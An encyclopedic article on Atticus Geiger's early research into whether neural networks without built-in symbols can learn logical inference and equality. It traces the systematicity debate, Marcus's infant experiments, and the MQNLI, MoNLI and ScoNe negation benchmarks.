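# Atticus Geiger's early research on logical inference and relational reasoning in neural networks

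## The dispute over symbols in neural networks before 2018

Atticus Geiger is an artificial intelligence researcher who studied at Stanford University, earning a bachelor's degree in symbolic systems (a programme that combines computer science, linguistics, philosophy and psychology), a master's in computer science and, in 2023, a doctorate in linguistics. Between 2017 and 2023, advised by the linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard, Geiger worked with various co-authors on whether neural networks without built-in symbols can learn rules that hold for any input. They studied rules for logical inference between English sentences and for the relation "same or different". This early work ended in October 2023, when Geiger started an independent research group on interpreting AI models.

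The question came out of a dispute that began in cognitive science in the 1980s over whether neural networks could model the human mind at all.

### What a network is and how it learns

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on that it receives from other units by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, adds the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The units are arranged in layers. An input layer holds the numbers that describe a word or a picture, one or more hidden layers transform them, and an output layer gives the answer. In a feed-forward network, activity runs once from input to output. A recurrent network also feeds its own earlier activity back in, which lets it process sequences.

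A neural network learns its weights from examples. Training usually starts from random weights, presents an example with a known answer, measures the error E in the output, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error: w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. Backpropagation computes the slope ∂E/∂w for each weight, working backwards from the output. After enough repetitions, the network usually answers correctly on its training examples. The slope for a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that the weight leads out of, so if an input unit stays at zero throughout training, the weights leading out of it never change.

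To find out whether a network has learned more than its training examples, researchers test it on examples they held back. A good score is stronger evidence when the held-back examples are less like the training ones. Suppose a network is trained to classify two syllables as the same or different. If a test pair is new but both syllables appeared in training, the network may succeed because it has memorized something about each of them. That memory doesn't help when the syllables themselves are new. The dispute was mostly about this harder kind of generalization.

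### The argument from systematicity

In the mid-1980s, neural networks became popular as models of the mind, an approach called connectionism. The best-known attack on it was *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published in 1988 by the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn. They contrasted connectionism with what they called the Classical view, which holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols, much as in an ordinary computer. On this view, complex symbols contain simpler ones as parts, and mental processes depend on how the parts are arranged.

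Their smallest example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A Classical machine writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The rule works for any P and any Q, however long. In a connectionist machine, one node is labeled "A and B", another is labeled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. Only the label has parts, not the node, and getting from "C and D" to "C" takes another connection between other nodes. The connectionist machine lacks the Classical machine's symbolic structure, which consists of discrete variables and rules that apply to whatever value a variable holds.

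Their main argument runs as follows.

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
3. A network either has representations with such parts, and processes that respond to their arrangement, or it does not.
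4. If it does not, the systematicity of thought remains a mystery.
5. If it does, the network merely implements a Classical machine, and the theory of thinking is still the Classical one.

To support the first premise, they compared knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is like that. They thought that animals were systematic too, and that a creature that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They granted that this was an empirical matter, but they were ready to bet on it.

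The fifth step, the "mere implementation" horn, rests on a distinction between levels. A conventional computer's circuits are also a network of elements that excite one another and switch at thresholds, but the computer is a Classical machine at the level where it handles representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to networks only as a rival to symbolic computation, not as an account of how brains carry it out. They concluded that connectionists could insist on unstructured representations, accept structure but keep association as the only mental process, accept that networks merely implement a Classical system, or claim that networks explain only some mental processes, perhaps those that amount to statistical inference.

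A trainer can always get a network to handle both sentences about John and the girl by showing it both. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why we don't find minds that have one ability without the other, and training on both sentences is a poor explanation. In posing their dilemma, they also passed quickly over a case that later became important, a network that starts with no symbols and acquires something like them in training. They would presumably have treated such a network as an implementation of a symbolic system, but it would still be a discovery for anyone who wants to know what training can produce.

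The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied in the same period that a network can have structured representations without being a Classical machine. Horgan and Tienson, in *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind*, later printed the exchange. Smolensky's method gives every constituent a vector (a list of numbers) and every role in the sentence another. It binds the two by multiplying each number in the one with each number in the other, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗, and then adds up the results. Leaving the verb aside:

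- "John loves the girl" = John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ beloved
- "The girl loves John" = girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ beloved

If John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), lover is (0.6, 0.8) and beloved is (−0.8, 0.6), the first sentence becomes a grid of four activities, with −1.8 and 2.6 in the top row and 0.4 and 2.2 in the bottom row. Each part of the sentence is spread over all four units, so no single unit stands for John. Multiplying the grid by the lover vector still gives back exactly (1, 2), the vector for John.

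Fodor, now writing with Brian McLaughlin, objected that the symbol for John is physically present whenever a Classical expression containing it is, and so can cause things to happen. In Smolensky's grid the symbol can only be recovered by calculation, and the activity of the units drives the network. They added that nothing about such networks guarantees systematicity, since one could as easily build a network that represents the first sentence and not the second. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of the many newer models met the challenge. Fodor was still arguing the case in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), almost a decade after the first paper. One difficulty was that the two camps did not share a test for whether a representation has parts, and this problem returned when Geiger's group began to look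 for symbols inside trained networks.

### Infants, syllables and the identity function

In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and three colleagues brought experimental evidence to the dispute. They played seven-month-old infants a two-minute stream of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard only sentences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" or "li na li", and others heard only ABB sentences, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences in both patterns made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Marcus and his colleagues measured how long each infant looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. Fifteen of the sixteen infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, and the average was 9.0 seconds, against 6.3 for the familiar pattern.

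Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In the first set of syllables, voiced and unvoiced consonants also followed the pattern, so the second experiment used syllables without that cue. The third compared AAB with ABB, because an infant could tell ABA from ABB by noticing whether a syllable came twice in a row. The results held in both experiments. Marcus and colleagues argued that syllable statistics could not explain the results, because the test syllables had never occurred before, so every transition between them had a frequency of zero. They proposed that infants learn algebraic rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

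Later studies have cast doubt on the finding about infants. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could, with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories, and found no difference in looking time. They also reported that a 2019 meta-analysis of more than 60 related studies had found an overall effect, but with signs that failed experiments had gone unpublished. Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025), in *ManyBabies 3*, used a looser version of the procedure to test 839 infants between five and twelve months old in 30 laboratories. They found strong evidence that there was no effect, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning. It is now doubtful that infants pick up such a rule from two minutes of speech. These results don't undermine the argument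 about networks, because adults clearly can judge whether two unfamiliar things are the same, and a model of the mind has to account for that ability whenever it develops.

In the 1999 paper, Marcus and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next syllable. This design, by Jeffrey Elman, keeps a short memory by copying the state of its hidden layer at each step and feeding the copy back in at the next. The network did well on the familiar stream and failed on the new syllables. They criticized the popular designs for having no explicit means of representing variables and the relations between them, but did not conclude that every possible network must fail.

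Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, explain Marcus's reasoning in terms of a "training space". Suppose three numbers encode each item and training includes (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The new item (1, 1, 0) lies inside the training space because each of its values occurred in the same position during training. The item (0, 1, 0) lies outside because the first number was never 0 in training, and a standard network will not predict a value it has never had to produce. If every syllable has its own input unit and output unit, any new syllable lies outside the space.

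Marcus's 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, extended the claim to feed-forward networks and to the identity function, which returns whatever it receives and is about the simplest rule there is. In the book's illustration, a network learns to copy even binary numbers, such as 1010 and 0100, which always end in 0. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110. The target for its last output unit was always 0 during training, and what the other output units learned about copying does not carry over to it, because training adjusts each output unit's incoming weights separately.

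The training examples fit "copy the first three digits and write 0" just as well as "copy", so the illustration is weaker evidence against neural networks than it first appears. People prefer "copy", and Marcus argued that standard networks have no mechanism for favoring it. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues later accepted that such networks fail, but attributed the failure to how they encode their inputs.

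### The replies of 1999

Several researchers answered Marcus and colleagues within months, with networks that did separate the two patterns. Each had changed something, and the two sides then argued about whether the change was legitimate.

Elman and Mark Seidenberg argued that the network lacked the infants' experience. The infants had heard speech for seven months before the experiment, whereas the network in the original paper started with no training. Seidenberg and Elman therefore first trained a simple recurrent network on 120 syllables, with one output unit indicating whether the current syllable repeated the one before. They then trained it to output 0 for ABA sentences and 1 for ABB sentences. On new syllables, it gave 0.004 and 0.008 for the two ABA sentences, and 0.853 and 0.622 for the two ABB sentences. Marcus objected that the first training signal is itself a symbolic rule,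 "if X equals Y then 1, otherwise 0", and that the infants had received neither such a signal nor examples of the other pattern. Seidenberg and Elman answered that an external signal puts no symbols into the network, and that calling the network's behaviour a "rule" gives up what had made rules an interesting alternative. Alhama and Zuidema agree that the signal did not make the network symbolic, but they wonder where an infant would get such a signal.

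Michiro Negishi instead changed how the input was encoded. Negishi's network received real numbers for the height of the vowel and the place in the mouth where the consonant forms, rather than units that are either on or off, and its prediction errors were larger for the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus replied that a unit that can hold any value and pass it on through a weight of 1 is already a variable. This reply seems hasty because, as Alhama and Zuidema point out, the hidden layer of such a network transforms every value nonlinearly and the feedback mixes in earlier values, so the network does not simply copy its input.

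Zoltan Dienes, Gerry Altmann and Shi-Jie Gao treated the new syllables as a second vocabulary with separate input and output units. After training the network on the first vocabulary, they kept some of its weights fixed and continued training it on the test sentences, each presented several times. Altmann and Dienes applied this model to the debate about infants in a letter to *Science*, *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*. The network's predictions were closer to the correct syllable for the familiar pattern than for the other. But when Marcus scored it by its single most active output unit, it switched between the two patterns. Whether the network passes therefore depends on how its output is scored, and the infant data do not determine which method is right.

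Alhama and Zuidema found this throughout the literature. Some modellers measured prediction error, while others measured the number of presentations a network needed, the average activity of a chosen unit, or the delay before the right unit responded. Most of these measures, like the infants' looking times, show only a different reaction to the two patterns. An infant who looks longer at "wo fe fe" may have learned ABA perfectly or may have noticed something much vaguer, and nobody tested whether infants could supply the missing third syllable. A difference in error can therefore satisfy a modeller who takes the infants as the standard, but one who takes the algebraic rule as the standard will want the correct syllable every time, even for inputs far from anything in training. A non-recurrent network from 1999, by Thomas Shultz, met the infant standard, but other researchers later showed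 that it failed on numbers outside its training range.

Other modellers gave their networks a component that detects repetitions, which to some extent concedes Marcus's point. Looking back on the debate, Geiger and colleagues saw a striking lack of agreement about what kind of generalization would show that a network had learned something suitably abstract. Alhama and Zuidema wrote in 2019 that even when networks did behave as if they followed a rule, it remained unclear how they did it.

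That left two questions open. The first was whether a network without built-in symbols could learn a rule that holds for any input if nobody built the rule into its design or training signal. The second was how to tell whether a network that answered correctly had learned the rule or a shortcut that gave the same answers on the test items.

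## Testing logical inference between sentences, 2018–2020

In 2018 Geiger and colleagues studied these questions in English sentences, using natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open, which NLI datasets label "neutral". For example, "Kim owns a black dog" entails "Kim owns a dog", contradicts "Kim owns no animals" and leaves open "Kim owns a cat".

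Many such inferences depend on lexical entailment, which is entailment between word meanings. For example, "pug" entails "dog" because every pug is a dog. In a plain sentence the relation carries over from the words to the sentences, so "Kim owns a pug" entails "Kim owns a dog". The word "not" reverses the direction, so "Kim does not own a dog" entails "Kim does not own a pug", but someone without a pug may still own another kind of dog. An expression that reverses entailment is called downward monotone. The rule applies to any two nouns related as "pug" and "dog" are, so it is a rule over variables, like the syllable patterns in the dispute about infants.

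### The 2018 stress tests

Most NLI datasets consisted of sentences written by people, and by 2018 several groups had found patterns in them that revealed the correct answers. In *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018) generated sentences from a template, such as "every tall kid happily kicks some large rock". The quantifiers were "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and every other word category had 100 words. The adjectives, the adverb and "does not" were optional. A theorem prover, a program that derives logical conclusions, labeled each sentence pair. Different content words were logically unrelated, so all the difficulty came from how quantifiers, negation and modifiers interact.

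After training on 500,000 sentence pairs, three common network designs each scored about 96% on 10,000 new pairs. The first was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer-lasting memory than Elman's. The second was an LSTM with attention, which can also draw on individual words of the premise while it processes the hypothesis. The third was a TreeNN, which combines word vectors step by step along a sentence's grammatical tree.

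The three networks scored between 27% and 36% on test pairs that were neutral only because two content words differed, such as "every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" and "every wild baker sells some rock". The networks had learned which quantifiers occurred and whether an adjective or adverb was present, but not which adjective or verb was used. Without that information, the second sentence looks like the first with the adverb removed. The pair then looks like an entailment, because anyone who madly rubs a rock also rubs a rock.

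Geiger and colleagues attributed the errors of the LSTM and the TreeNN to a bottleneck. Both networks compress each sentence into 100 numbers before comparing the two sentences, and this loses the identity of the content words. A fourth network, CompTreeNN, scored 99.85%. It avoids the bottleneck by processing both sentences as one tree, starting from matching pairs of words, such as the two verbs, and passing on the relation between them.

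### What makes a test fair

Withholding more combinations from training makes a test better at distinguishing learning a rule from memorization, but a network may then fail only because the training data didn't determine the right answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that some earlier tests had this flaw. For example, a 2013 test removed from training every example that showed how a certain pair of quantifiers behaves, so a learner could only guess.

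Their definition of a fair task starts from a composition tree, which computes an answer in steps. The leaves hold the parts of the input. Each node a above the leaves has a function, Func(a), that computes a's value from the values of the nodes directly below it. The top node's value is the answer. In arithmetic, the values would be numbers and the functions operations such as plus and minus.

They then describe a simple learner that receives the tree and, for each training example, the correct value at every node. It memorizes what each function returned for each input, and on a new example it looks up the values one node at a time. A training set is fair if this learner, once trained on it, answers every possible input correctly. This is guaranteed if, for every node a and every input i that Func(a) can receive, some training example produces i at that node.

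Their smallest example uses sentences of propositional logic such as "T ⇒ not F". Here T is true, F is false, and "⇒" means "if … then", which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A sentence can also have an operator that changes nothing, written here as "same", in place of "not". This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences, and four of them are enough for training.

| Training sentence | Value at the lower node | Value of the whole |
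|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ same F | same F = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| T ⇒ not F | not F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
| F ⇒ not T | not T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| F ⇒ same T | same T = T | F ⇒ T = T |

The four sentences cover both inputs to "not", both inputs to "same" and all four inputs to "⇒". For the unseen sentence "T ⇒ not T", the learner looks up not T = F and then T ⇒ F = F, which is correct. It can evaluate the other three unseen sentences the same way. Half the sentences are enough because "⇒" receives only a truth value from the node below, regardless of how that value was computed.

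The values at the lower node are essential. If the learner were given only the truth value of each whole sentence, it could learn that "not" makes everything true. It would still evaluate all four training sentences correctly, but it would wrongly evaluate "T ⇒ not T" as true.

A fair task is solvable but may still be easy. Training on all eight sentences, for example, would also be fair. Fairness is also defined for a learner that has the right tree from the start. A network without the tree can fit the same data in other ways, just as Marcus's network could fit even numbers in binary by always ending them in 0. A network that fails a fair task therefore doesn't favor the step-by-step solution, but its own solution may still fit the training data.

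### MQNLI and the diagnosis of architecture

To build a fair task from sentences, Geiger and colleagues used natural logic, a method of reasoning directly on them. They used Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning's version, which has seven possible relations between phrases, including entailment and reverse entailment. For example, when "every animal" is compared with "some dog", "animal" stands in reverse entailment to "dog" at the lower node because it is the more general word. The function for the pair "every" and "some" then turns this relation into entailment, since whatever holds of every animal holds of some dog.

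The resulting dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), used the 2018 template, which allows more than 10²⁶ different sentence pairs. In its hardest version, the 500,000 training examples covered only the combinations that fairness requires. The networks also learned to label eleven pairs of matching phrases within each example, because the simple learner had received a value at every node.

The table compares accuracy on this task with the 2018 results. CBoW is a baseline that averages word vectors and ignores word order, and CompTreeNTN is a CompTreeNN with a more powerful function for combining vectors.

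| Network | 2018, all test pairs | 2018, pairs that depend on word identity | 2019, hardest fair task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 69.7% | 82.3% | 54.0% |
| LSTM | 95.6% | 26.9% | 52.5% |
| TreeNN | 96.0% | 31.1% | 53.7% |
| LSTM with attention | 95.8% | 35.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | 99.9% | 98.1% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | – | – | 90.3% |

Guessing would give about 33%, so the four standard networks had learned something. But the LSTM scored 98.4% on its training data and 52.5% on the test, which suggests that it had mostly memorized the training examples. Doubling the length of the word vectors made almost no difference. When Geiger and colleagues added training examples that repeated the necessary information, both CompTree networks soon reached 100%, while the standard networks made large gains only when memorization was nearly enough. Without the phrase labels, every network failed the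 hardest version.

The 2019 paper concluded that the problem was the models' architecture. Natural logic compares premise and hypothesis at every step, from single words up to whole sentences, while CBoW, the LSTM and the TreeNN compare them only at the end. Attention lets an LSTM match individual words, but not go on to compare larger and larger phrases. The CompTree networks can do this because their designers built in the tree and the word matching. Their success is therefore a weak reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who would have said that the designers had supplied the structure.

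Two years later, a general-purpose network did about as well. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a standard BERT-based classifier on the hardest version of MQNLI. It scored 88.5%, while a BiLSTM, an LSTM that processes text in both directions, scored 46.3%. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each layer updates every word's vector using the vectors of all the other words. Its result showed that a network doesn't need a built-in tree to do well on MQNLI. Architecture may still matter, because the BiLSTM also received the premise and hypothesis as one text and failed, whereas BERT can compare them again at each of its twelve layers.

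The 2019 and 2021 results are not directly comparable, however. The earlier networks began with random vectors for artificial words, so they had to learn even "every" and "not" from the task. BERT had already been trained on ordinary English text, a step called pretraining. The 2021 experiment also used real English words and split "not every" into two words, so that BERT could use what it had learned about them. Geiger and colleagues did not report a BERT trained on MQNLI from random weights, so the results cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of BERT's design. BERT also depended on the phrase labels, scoring 54.5% without them. CompTreeNTN, which the 2021 comparison left out, had done slightly better than BERT did with the labels.

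### MoNLI and the word "not"

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) moved to more natural sentences and a single rule, that "not" reverses lexical entailment. They took sentences from SNLI, a large NLI dataset, and replaced a noun in each with a more general or more specific one from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They used only replacements that also occur in SNLI. Each swap gave two examples, one with the original sentence as the premise and one with it as the hypothesis. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the reverse pair is neutral.

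They built these examples by hand and removed unnatural ones. The dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 1,202 examples in which "not" applies to the changed noun and 1,476 in which it doesn't. Because the sentences and the new nouns all came from SNLI, unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a failure by a network trained on SNLI.

The table shows how four networks performed after training on SNLI, and again after further training ("fine-tuning") on part of the negated examples. ESIM is an LSTM-based network that matches words across the two sentences.

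| Network | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | With "not", after fine-tuning | SNLI, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 78.9%, 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 81.6%, 74.6% |
| ESIM | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9%, 56.9% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8%, 90.5% |

BERT's 2.2% accuracy is more informative than a score at chance would have been. Half the examples are entailments and half are neutral, so a network that guessed whenever "not" appeared would get about 50%. BERT was wrong almost every time, so it must have responded consistently to the relation between the nouns and given the answer that would have been right without "not".

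The training data may explain this. Only 38 examples in SNLI have negation in both sentences, so a network could do very well on SNLI without learning how "not" affects entailment. Geiger and colleagues also added MNLI, another NLI dataset, which has about 18,000 such examples. This hardly changed the results, but they noted that even these examples may not involve the kind of inference that MoNLI tests.

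The fine-tuning experiment filled this gap in the data. Geiger and colleagues made it a systematic generalization task by splitting the negated examples so that the networks had to apply the reversal to nouns that never changed in the training examples. All four networks scored at least 90%, but only BERT kept its accuracy on SNLI, while ESIM's fell to 56.9%.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The test had 200 examples built around six nouns, and 152 of the examples used "dog" or "building". Every fine-tuning and test example contained "not", so a network could pass by always reversing the relation between the nouns, without checking for "not". Even CBoW passed, although it ignores word order. BERT's steady score on SNLI makes this shortcut less likely in its case.

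Pretraining was essential. Without any training on SNLI, BERT scored 96.7% and ESIM, which used pretrained word vectors, scored 98.0%. Without pretraining, they scored 62.3% and 35.5%. This fits the idea of fairness, because the fine-tuning examples don't show how the test nouns relate to each other, so a network must learn this elsewhere. BERT's 62.3% is still above chance, which Geiger and colleagues took as a sign of accidental clues in the dataset. They also considered success on the task weak evidence that a network computes the relation between the nouns and then reverses it, since different internal processes can give the same answers. They therefore examined BERT's internal vectors with probes and interventions.

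### Two negations in one sentence

*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), a project that included Geiger, tested whether a network can tell which words a "not" applies to and how it handles two negations in one sentence, neither of which MoNLI had tested. It turned each of MoNLI's 1,202 negated examples into a set of six. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the negation doesn't apply to "horse", so changing "horse" to "racehorse" has the same effect as in a sentence without negation. In "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", two negations apply to "horse" and cancel out.

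After training on MoNLI and other NLI data, DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 100% on sentences with one relevant negation but only 8.9% when two negations cancelled out. It scored 87.5% with one irrelevant negation and 99.5% with two. It had apparently learned to reverse entailment when negation applied, but not to reverse it a second time. After training on ScoNe examples as well, it scored 100% on all six kinds of sentence, so the failures were again due to a gap in the training data.

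She and colleagues also tested InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, without training it on the task. Its best score was 82%, when it was given a few worked examples and told to reason step by step. A program that ignored negation would score about 66%, and InstructGPT did badly on the same sentences as such a program would. It scored 69% on sentences with one relevant negation and less than 50% when the sentence also had an irrelevant one. Its failure on ScoNe depended partly on the form of the question. When they asked the same model to complete short stories, such as one in which Glen, who is not a fan of learning math, finds out that calculus is compulsory, its endings fitted the negation in 92% to 95% of cases.

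### Negation in newer language models

*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) repeated the original MoNLI result with larger versions of BERT and its relative RoBERTa. When trained on SNLI alone, both scored 6.0% on negated MoNLI examples. Fine-tuning directly on MoNLI and ScoNe produced nearly perfect scores. Without fine-tuning, two small Llama 3.2 language models scored 43.5% and 48.5% on the negated MoNLI examples, close to guessing. The largest language model in the experiment had 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), so these results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. BERT's 2.2% is best read as a finding about training on SNLI.

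Some newer models handle simple negation almost perfectly. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, asked models whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" was true, false or undecided, given statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA". Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, was right 98.9% of the time even when two of the three statements were about something else. Three of the seven models scored above 85% on every test, while the other four scored below 60% when the claim and the statement described different events. The task is easier than MoNLI in that it involves no lexical entailment.

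Even commercial models still make mistakes with other uses of "not". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" often still answered "Madrid". When "not" was added to questions a model had answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. These questions are unusual, and they require finding an alternative answer rather than judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the failures don't show that the models would fail on MoNLI.

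In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy also differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that models with publicly available weights often gave wrong answers even though some of their internal components processed the negation correctly. Attention in the late layers favored simple shortcuts, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers switched off the parts responsible.

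## Learning "same" and "different" without built-in symbols, 2020–2023

In the language experiments, a network that had learned the rule could still fail because it lacked a fact about a word. Over the same years, Geiger and Potts worked with the psychologists Alexandra Carstensen and Michael Frank on the rule for judging whether two things are the same, which needs no vocabulary. They presented their first results at a cognitive science conference in 2020. The full paper, *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, appeared in *Psychological Review* in 2023.

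### Why equality is the test case

Equality is a simple and common relation, and it is completely abstract because two things of any kind can be the same. Marcus had used it to argue that standard networks do not learn rules over variables.

Research on how easily animals and children learn equality has produced confusing results. Bees learn it in a few trials. But most apes fail a seemingly similar task, in which they see the pair AA and must choose BB rather than CD, unless they have had language training or other special preparation. Toddlers can learn that two matching blocks switch on a music box, yet children of four to six often fail. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), only humans and chimpanzees have successfully judged whether two pairs show the same relation, but Geiger and colleagues also cite crows that managed a task of this kind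 after training on simpler ones.

One traditional explanation is that a creature that passes such a test has a mental symbol for "same". Geiger and colleagues objected that bees and newborn infants would then have the symbol too, and it would no longer explain why some of these tasks are so much harder than others. Animals also tend to learn gradually, over hundreds or thousands of trials, and to keep making mistakes, which resembles how a neural network learns more than it resembles grasping a rule.

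To find out whether a network could learn equality in general, Geiger and his coauthors tested it only on objects that had never occurred in training. The test pairs had nothing in common with the training pairs except that both consisted of vectors of the same length.

### How the inputs encode objects

Whether a network passes this test depends on how its input vectors encode the objects. In a featural representation, each dimension stands for one object or one nameable property. In a non-featural representation, the information is spread over all dimensions. Two colored blocks could have these vectors, for example:

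| Encoding | Red triangle | Blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Featural, one dimension per object ("one-hot") | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Featural, with dimensions for red, blue and number of sides | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 4) |
| Non-featural, random | (0.3, −0.8, 0.1) | (−0.6, 0.2, 0.9) |

One-hot vectors prevent generalization because training never changes the weights from an input unit that stays at 0. When a block first appears in the test, the weights from its unit still have their random starting values, so the network's answer is arbitrary.

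Binary properties cause a milder form of the same problem. A network trained on a red square and a blue circle may handle a blue square, but if no circle appeared in training, the weights for "circle" are untrained. A unit for height, which takes a different value for each object, avoids this problem because it is active throughout training. Nameable features therefore cause the problem only when their units stay at zero during training. Random vectors avoid it because every dimension is active for every object.

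Geiger and colleagues therefore attributed the failure that Marcus had reported to the inputs. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) later proved that the failure is unavoidable for feed-forward networks with one-hot inputs and the usual training methods, even though weights that solve the task exist. Such a network has separate input units for the first and the second object. Suppose C and D never occur in training. Swapping the units for C and D in the second position then makes no difference to training, but it turns the pair CC into CD. The network's average output over the random starting weights must therefore be the same for CC, which is "same", and CD, which is "different". If the correct outputs are 1 and −1, the expected squared error on at least one of the pairs is 1 or more, however long training lasts.

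This argument fails with random vectors, because C has the same vector in both positions and shares its dimensions with the training objects. Switching to random vectors is a small change. Tong and Pehlevan (2025) point out in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* that it amounts to keeping the one-hot inputs and adding a fixed table that turns each object into a vector. The table contains no rule for equality, but it guarantees that the network always receives identical vectors for identical objects, which Geiger and colleagues openly assumed.

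Transformers also use one table of vectors for all positions, and their attention heads compare these vectors with each other. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn relations such as "same" and apply them to unseen symbols if the training data is large and varied enough. They also proved that transformers with very long vectors fail to copy an unseen symbol, a new version of Marcus's identity-function task. Adding one trainable number to each attention head corrects this failure.

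### A solution by hand and its limit

Before training any networks, it is worth asking whether a network with one hidden layer can represent equality at all. Geiger and colleagues showed that it can, using hidden units with the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. For each dimension i of the vectors a and b, one hidden unit computes ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) and another computes ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ). At most one of the two is above 0, and their sum is the size of the difference. Adding up all the hidden units gives a distance between the vectors:

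d(a, b) = Σ [ReLU(aᵢ − bᵢ) + ReLU(bᵢ − aᵢ)] = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

The network can use d as its score for "different" and a small positive constant c as its score for "same". If it gives the answer with the higher score, it answers "same" whenever d is less than c.

If a = (0.3, −0.5) and b = (0.1, 0.2), then a − b = (0.2, −0.7), which ReLU turns into (0.2, 0), and b − a = (−0.2, 0.7), which becomes (0, 0.7). The distance is 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9, so with c = 0.1 the network correctly outputs "different". For two copies of a, every hidden unit gives 0 and the output is "same". But if b is (0.3, −0.45), the distance is 0.05 and the network wrongly outputs "same". A smaller c would correct this error, and for any finite set of pairs some c is small enough, but there are always closer pairs that the network gets wrong.

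Changing the weights or adding layers cannot remove the problem. Let g(a, b) be the score for "same" minus the score for "different". Networks of this kind are continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes g by an arbitrarily small amount. If the network is right about the pair (x, x), then g(x, x) is positive. So g is still positive for (x, x + ε) when ε is tiny, and the network calls two different vectors the same. The only way to avoid this is to count a tie as "same". With c = 0, the scores tie only when the vectors are identical, so the network is always right. In practice the limit hardly matters, since two random vectors are rarely that close.

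The proof that a solution exists does not show that training finds it. Tong and Pehlevan found that trained networks tend towards a different one, which in its simplest form uses four hidden units to compute

f(a, b) = |Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)| − ρ |Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)|

and answers "same" when f is positive. For identical vectors the second part disappears, leaving a positive number. For two unrelated random vectors, the chance of a correct answer is (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94% when ρ is 10 and 99% when it is 100. In their trained networks, the hidden units that favored "same" gave the two objects nearly identical weights, and those that favored "different" gave them opposite weights. The networks had thus learned to compare the objects, although nothing in their design told them to.

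### The four experiments

In the first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to tell whether two random vectors were identical. Half the training pairs were identical, and no pair appeared twice. The network did better than chance on new vectors almost immediately and was nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. It learned equality faster when the vectors were pretrained. To pretrain them, the researchers taught another network to classify the objects they represented by up to ten arbitrary yes-or-no properties, comparable to "blue" or "four-sided", and let the training adjust the vectors.

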